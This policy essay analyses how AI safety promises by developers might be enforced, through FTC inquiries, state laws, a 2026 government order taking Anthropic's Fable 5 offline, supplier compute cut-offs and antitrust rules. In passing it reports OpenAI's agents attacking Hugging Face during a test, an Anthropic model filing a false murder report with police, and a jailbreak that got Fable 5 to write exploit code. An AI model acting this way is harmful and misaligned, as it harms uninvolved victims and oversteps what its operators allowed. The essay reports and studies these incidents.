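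Most of the other losses have only been predicted. When Anthropic applied to list its shares, it warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and that a federal inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings do not show how likely the losses are.

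OpenAI lost little from the breach, partly because its customers were not the victims. An attack by OpenAI's agents on another company during a test gives someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters little reason to leave. A bank that lets the same agents work on its own computers has more reason to leave, since it could be the next victim.

Customers also have few better alternatives. By late September Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents of their own, and Common Dreams cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published that month, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Distrust of a whole industry may lead voters to demand regulation, but it does not move business from one developer to another, so it does not reward the more careful company.

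### When breaking a promise is against the law

The law offers some backing for promises that customers will not enforce. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices, even if the company made the claim voluntarily. Londono therefore thinks the FTC could punish a company that breaks a public safety promise.

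Facebook, now part of Meta, told users they could control who saw their information, and the FTC accused it of breaking that promise. In 2012, Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading people about privacy. The FTC later found that it had violated the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for the violation. For a first deception, however, the FTC can usually do little more than order a company to stop.

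The loose wording of the accord would also make a deception case difficult. Its statement that "we believe each company should" hire an auditor is an opinion, and a company doesn't make it false by failing to hire one. The case would be much easier if the company falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls. The FTC would still have to show that the claim was likely to matter to consumers, many of whom have never heard of the accord.

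The day after the executives signed it, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). According to Infobae, citing Axios and Reuters, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

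By early November the FTC had not filed a case against either company, and an investigation does not mean the agency has accused them of wrongdoing. Khan doubted that the agency would seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. He has also warned them not to use safety as an excuse to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

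Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the government's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which held the December meeting with the companies. The task force is considering whether existing liability laws can be used against AI companies that do wrong. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing law will punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that the law punishes them only after the damage is done.

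#### State laws

Some states have turned companies' own promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The News International reports that in September 2026 California also became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits.

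SB 53 largely lets developers decide what to put in their safety policies. A developer can weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The law does prohibit a developer from leaving a promise on its website while secretly ignoring it.

The fine is also small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a test that its policy requires and releasing a model a month early. Even if the state were certain to catch it, a fine of $1 million would take away only 1 per cent of the gain. The law deters more if the attorney general's case also alerts customers or gives the FTC evidence of deception.

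### Why outsiders find out late

All these penalties depend on someone learning of the breach. When a certificate authority issues a bad certificate, anyone can find it in a public log. Most promises by frontier developers concern work inside the company, such as how they test a model or guard its weights, and outsiders have no such log to search.

Developers are sometimes slow to discover incidents involving their own models, and slow to disclose them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. In its technical report, OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That same month, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false murder report, which the company did not disclose until months later. According to Infobae, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed telling the authorities about some incidents, and the task force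 has since ordered all AI companies to report incidents immediately. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) also links the FTC's inquiry to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

Hugging Face could at least see that it was under attack. But if a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, there is no victim to complain, so even a law merchant would never hear of it. An outsider who learns of an incident may also struggle to tell what it proves. Ferguson said that records of the incidents showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own. If so, the incidents would be evidence of bad instructions more than of bad controls.

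On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not other companies did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who work at a company every day could notice that a team had skipped a test, or that a model was about to be released over its testers' objections, whereas an ordinary auditor arrives at an agreed time and sees mainly what the company has prepared. Their presence raises p, the chance that a breach comes to light, in the basic condition for keeping a promise.

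Having an evaluator does not by itself raise n, the number of customers or other partners who would withdraw after a broken promise. An evaluator who may report only to the company's managers adds little to the internal team the accord already calls for. To support a sanction, he would need to be able to tell a regulator or the public without the company being able to remove him for it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals, but he could still publish whether the company had kept each promise without publishing how the model works.

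Evaluators can also face government scrutiny. The FTC's inquiry covers METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse some of their incidents. Investigators could learn from METR's records what the companies knew. But if outside evaluators come to expect subpoenas, companies may become more careful about what they share with them.

In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies made further promises of access when they joined Canada, France and four other countries in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

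## Access cut-offs in the AI industry in 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed it could take a developer's best models off the market within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

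According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

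This was a state order, not a non-legal sanction. The department could forbid Anthropic to serve customers who still wanted to buy, whereas a supplier that refuses to deal with a developer can withhold only its own goods. The case is still evidence of how much a developer will concede to get its customers back.

### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

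*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account of the government's side. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the department turned to export controls as a last resort. He also said the jailbreak could yield a working cyber weapon, and he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

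Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that all eight other models tested could write the same exploit code. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

These tests suggest that the Amazon technique did little harm by itself, although Anthropic ran them and had a stake in the result. Officials also had to consider what else might get past the same safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable's safeguards had failed more broadly, the public would have had those abilities too.

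The case for acting first is stronger if Anthropic really had refused to fix the problem. In its statement that day, Anthropic did not mention being asked to fix it, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had not clearly broken a promise, because it had promised strong safeguards, not perfect ones, and had warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

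### An export rule without public criteria

The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. They can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also require a single company to get a licence, with immediate effect, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

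Rozenshtein found this authority plausible but uncertain. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, and export rules have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing rules did not cover it adequately. The department could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they help people build cyber weapons. That would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, which was in dispute.

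Rozenshtein also called the order "standardless". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities, so rival developers could not tell from the order what they had to avoid. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had argued for such a power, combined with outside risk assessments and protection against political favouritism.

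The need for speed only partly answers this criticism. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak certificates within three hours, and anyone could check the evidence against them. Publishing details of a jailbreak might help attackers, but the department could have published the standard it was applying.

### How Anthropic got its customers back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

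Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to three things:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

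Anthropic published more detailed promises. It said it would let government testers try its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It would also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

Unlike the White House accord, this settlement had a stated penalty and someone able to impose it. The penalty could be large. If a model earns its developer $10 million a day, eighteen days off the market would cost $180 million, 180 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

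The terms have two weaknesses. Promises to cooperate are vague, so only the department can say whether Anthropic has kept them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. The department can also reimpose controls when "circumstances change", so Anthropic could lose access after keeping every promise, which gives it less reason to keep them.

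The order may have influenced other companies. Axios also reported that in late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small set of approved customers, after a government request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but such a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's models offline.

### Who bore the cost

Anthropic lost sales, but the order also hurt people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. It was meant to prevent cyberattacks, yet it suddenly took Mythos 5 away from organisations that used it to defend their systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Foreign defenders also waited longer to regain access, because the list of 26 June covered American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating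 access for its international partners.

Software developers who had started using Fable 5 lost access to it without warning. They could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage. The ban on foreign staff could also have delayed fixing the safeguards, since some of the researchers needed for the work might not have been American.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) accepts that the US government will sometimes need to cut off access, but proposes limits on how it does so. For allies and trusted partners, Chavez wants the government to normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for real emergencies. He also wants it to choose the narrowest restriction that works and keep essential services such as health care running. G7 leaders reportedly discussed a channel through which trusted allies could regain access.

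Chavez also warns that every visible cut-off gives foreign customers another reason to replace American technology, and that some may turn to Chinese suppliers. Cutting customers off therefore encourages them to improve their outside options, which weakens the next threat. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic could therefore expect the government to be under some pressure to settle, though Anthropic had far more to lose from waiting.

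### Punished for keeping its own limits

Some people suspected the June order was partly revenge for an earlier dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in March 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

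On 4 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. The contractor ban took the punishment beyond a bilateral one by restricting other customers' use of the products. Anthropic estimated that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

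Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one for violating Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

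On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude. The department's concern is serious, because an army cannot safely depend on a tool that may stop working when its maker disapproves of the mission. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions.

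Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction between openly enforcing limits and deceiving a customer through secret sabotage matters for any company that makes commitments, because a customer who knows the limits can buy elsewhere. The department could have protected itself from Anthropic's limits by ending its own use of Claude, although it might still have worried about contractors whose work depended on the model.

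The ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing among other things that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

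If Anthropic's estimate of its losses is roughly right, it lost far more by keeping these two limits than it is known to have lost by dropping its pledge to pause development that February. A developer guided by these two episodes would make fewer promises.

### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

Companies can also cut off each other's access without a government's help. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

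Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about 11 weeks, but said Cursor would get none of its future models.

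OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of use. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, which OpenAI's terms forbid. These complaints were about broken promises, though not promises about safety, and Cursor itself had not broken any. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell says in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure".

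OpenAI also had a reason to hurt SpaceX. xAI competes with OpenAI, and Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against the company. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was protecting its models or trying to hurt a rival, because it would have cut off Cursor in either case.

SpaceX had little to fear from the threat, and Musk said he "couldn't care less". OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic did not join the exclusion, and one of its co-founders promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could still have used many of them inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or installing its extension, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained.

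OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept its access to OpenAI's models and gained access to the newest ones, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections for the use of the models and their outputs.

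The threat may have won OpenAI those protections, but neither company has published them in any detail. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch about commercial motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, while SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. SpaceX may also have hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month.

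## Whether chip, cloud and model suppliers could enforce AI safety commitments

Cursor could dismiss the threat of losing OpenAI's models because they handled only about 5 per cent of its traffic. A frontier developer would find it much harder to replace its *compute*, the chips and data centres it uses to train and run AI models. Compute suppliers could therefore, in principle, impose the kind of penalty that the White House accord lacks. Nvidia signed the accord alongside five developers, but the accord does not commit it to stop selling to a company that breaks its commitments.

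### What suppliers could withhold

| What a developer could lose | Who controls it | How easily the developer could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | Slowly, but chips already installed keep working |
| Rented data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | With difficulty, because capacity is scarce |
| Sales through cloud platforms | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Partly, by selling directly |
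| Rivals' models | Other developers | Easily, by using its own |
| Capital | Investors, including some suppliers | It depends on how much cash the developer has |
| Insurance | Insurers | Cover for an AI catastrophe may not exist yet |

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing shows how much one developer depends on its suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic must make minimum payments to three cloud companies, even for capacity it doesn't use. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the SpaceX payments at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

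Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. These sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The three companies could cut off much of Anthropic's compute and nearly half of its sales, although some customers would then buy from Anthropic directly.

Other developers are less exposed to exclusion by suppliers. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and Meta mostly supplies itself. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), xAI runs on SpaceX's Colossus 2 supercomputer, while Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

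Several suppliers also own stakes in their customers. Amazon owns roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic, and Google and Microsoft have invested in it too. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

No single chip designer could stop Anthropic, because it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have more power, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that measures further up the supply chain are less precise. A chip factory cannot single out one model, whereas a cloud company can suspend one customer or even one job.

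Investors would have little immediate hold over Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, so it may need investors again in a few years.

Denying a developer access to its rivals' models would rarely hurt it, and where it did, the punishment might backfire. Members of Project Glasswing, a security group run by Anthropic, can use the company's Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in important software. A developer shut out of such a group as a punishment would become easier to hack.

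### Proposals to use compute as a penalty

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks and airlines, which have to check who their customers are and turn some away. Compute providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, and verify that customers were following the rules. They would also enforce the rules by limiting or ending a violator's access. For example, a provider might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down one that was spreading like a computer worm.

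In this scheme the provider enforces public rules and reports violations to a regulator. Heim and colleagues built on a 2023 order by President Biden that required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. The government revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cloud company could still write similar conditions into its own contracts.

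Other proposals would exclude whole countries. In 2023, Robert Trager, one of Heim's co-authors, and other colleagues suggested that an international body should certify jurisdictions whose AI rules met a common standard. Participating states would ban trade in AI chips and AI products with uncertified jurisdictions. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this would give a government a reason to join even if it cared little about the risk.

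A November 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues combines export controls with constant monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime based on it. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. They would also track chip production to ensure that new chips went only to those centres. Companies could keep running existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding limits inside the chips that halt a training run when it reaches the threshold.

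These plans all need governments to act. The closest private equivalent in 2026 was a condition Musk stated in May, after SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. He posted that "we reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' press release did not include this condition. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

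Musk hardly needed the condition to end the deal. SpaceX told investors that either company could do so with 90 days' notice, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Musk instead described a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he promises Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but adds that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. A supplier that can leave for any reason has a powerful threat, but Anthropic cannot remove it by behaving well.

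### When a cut-off would deter a breach

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by breaking a safety promise, perhaps by releasing a model before finishing its tests. Losing all its compute for three months would cost it $1.5 billion a month, or $4.5 billion in total.

A full $4.5 billion loss looks more than large enough to deter a breach, but the developer does better by breaking the promise if only half of its compute is affected, outsiders have a 0.6 chance of detecting the breach, and suppliers have a 0.5 chance of following through. The expected loss is then $4.5 billion × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or $0.675 billion.

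| Compute affected | Chance of detection | Chance that suppliers follow through | Expected loss | Enough to deter a gain of $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.6 | 0.5 | $0.675 billion | No |
| All | 0.6 | 0.5 | $1.35 billion | No |
| Half | 0.9 | 1 | $2.025 billion | Barely |
| All | 0.6 | 1 | $2.7 billion | Yes |
| All | 0.9 | 1 | $4.05 billion | Yes |

Improving any two of coverage, detection and follow-through is enough here, but improving only one is not. Suppliers could instead threaten a longer cut-off, but with the weak figures in the top row, it would have to last about nine months, and suppliers would be even less likely to carry it out.

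The table also assumes that losing half the compute does half the damage, but a developer would protect its most valuable work. Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so it might still have served all of them with half its capacity. It would have had to cut research, which could put it far behind rivals but would not immediately reduce its income.

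### Would suppliers give up the revenue?

A supplier that cuts off a large customer loses money too. SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the full rate, three months without Anthropic would cost SpaceX about $9.3 billion unless it found another customer. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would lose rent and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares.

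A supplier loses less by cutting off a developer while compute is scarce. Anthropic says its customers consistently want more than it has the compute to supply, and if other developers are in the same position, they would rent the compute Anthropic lost. That would change if demand for AI fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has fixed commitments to its suppliers while its own customers can leave at any time. A supplier with idle data centres would be very reluctant to turn away a customer that had to keep paying.

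Contracts could help suppliers enforce safety commitments. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises companies to check what happens to a compute contract if the supplier does not consent to its transfer. The supplier may be able to end the contract or demand the remaining minimum payments early. A similar clause for safety breaches could make a developer pay for capacity it had lost the right to use.

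If a supplier cut off a customer for an alleged breach, still received the full payment, and rented the same chips to someone else, it would profit from the accusation. A clause compensating suppliers should therefore cover only the income they can't replace by renting the chips to others. Suppliers that compete with their customers, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic, would also gain if the customer fell behind. That makes them more willing to punish a breach, but also more inclined to see one where there is none.

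### Could the developer go elsewhere?

Anthropic has at least four large suppliers, so it would lose only part of its supply if one of them cut it off. A developer could also move its work quietly. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing across several others, or across several countries, and that each provider's records cover only its own machines.

A developer could close some of these gaps itself by putting the same safety clause in all its supply contracts. Lenders often use a similar clause that treats a default on one loan as a default on the others. The developer would agree separately with each supplier, so the suppliers would not need to negotiate with each other. It could also promise not to move the forbidden work elsewhere during a cut-off.

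For the next few years, suppliers can withhold only what they have not yet delivered, so they cannot cut off compute that a developer already owns. Ansari examined 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or control AI. Meters built into chips could in theory count calculations wherever the chips were, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

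Enforcement may also get harder over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that an agreement can hold only if every place with enough compute to break it is under control. As dangerous models need less compute, more places have enough to build them, until a policy reaches what they call its "enforcement breaking point". Cut-offs by a handful of cloud companies would reach that point early, because there are many more small data centres than large ones.

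### Which promises can a supplier check?

Nobody can tell from a power meter whether an AI has "harmed humanity". Some contracts avoid this problem by letting the supplier act without a reason. ConductAtlas' *Together AI Terms of Service* (2026) quotes one cloud company's terms, which let it suspend a customer "at any time, with or without cause". Such a term protects the company but does not specify what the customer must do.

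Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work used. Programs that classify this work have been 95 per cent accurate at recognising AI training, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to fool them. A provider cannot tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test unless it has access to the customer's code and data.

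A cloud company could check whether a developer had kept a promise not to start a training run above a certain size before a certain date. To check a promise to test a model for biological risks, it would have to rely on someone inside the developer, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept.

Promises about how a developer divides its compute are especially hard to check. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that enforcing them would require clear distinctions between compute used to serve customers, compute used for safety research and compute used for research that makes models more capable. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, but it relied on best-effort labels for a single week. Staff who expected a penalty for a low figure could easily relabel some of their work.

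### What if the supplier is wrong?

Wrongful cut-offs weaken the threat of exclusion, as wrongful expulsions do among traders. In the strongest version of the example, a one-in-ten chance of cutting off an honest developer reduces the expected cost of cheating from $4.05 billion to $3.6 billion, which is still enough to deter the developer. If the chance is one in two, the cost falls to $1.8 billion and the developer cheats.

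A cut-off harms the developer's customers whether or not the accusation is true. When the government's order of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models offline, organisations that had broken no rule lost tools they relied on. Terms.Law notes that most service agreements excuse a supplier for interruptions caused by law or government order. It suggests that these interruptions should count towards the customer's right to leave, and that fees should stop after a stated period. A contract that allows safety cut-offs could give the developer's customers these protections too.

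### Antitrust and the exemption that developers wanted

Suppliers who jointly cut off a developer could face antitrust liability in the United States, as did the dress designers who boycotted shops. Developers who agree to slow down could face it too. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts automatically condemn an agreement between competitors whose only purpose is to limit output, however good the reason. Courts would probably be more lenient toward companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

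Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust rules in his September essay (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By 7 October, AI companies had reportedly approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). But OpenAI's Chris Lehane says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can work together on safety without a waiver (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

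Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that a 2014 government statement on sharing information about cyberattacks could serve as a template. But that statement covers technical warnings and does not clearly protect an agreement about when to release a model.

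Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a joint slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks that developers hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of presenting delays as a side effect of shared safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe is lawful because it increases output in the long run. Cooperation can also hold safety back. European carmakers who worked together on cleaner engines were fined about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required.

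The legal limits matter because slowing down may be the more important promise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare developers who race with developers who coordinate. The audits in the White House accord increase safety effort but do not directly change speed. In the model, over 90 per cent of the gap between racing and coordination comes from the race itself. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, and lose about 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit. The model is simplified, but its results suggest that suppliers could enforce every promise in the accord without slowing anyone down.

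A supplier can avoid most of the antitrust risk by making its own contract with a developer and deciding alone whether to enforce it, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. It could also ask the Justice Department to review its plan beforehand. If all the suppliers adopted identical clauses after a private meeting, a court might infer that they had agreed to act together. That inference is weaker if the developer proposed the clause for its own reasons.

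### Would it protect the biggest companies?

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Cut-offs could also favour large developers, because a new developer that rents everything could lose its whole business, while Google could go on training models in its own data centres. If Google also wrote the rules for its cloud customers, it could set standards that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

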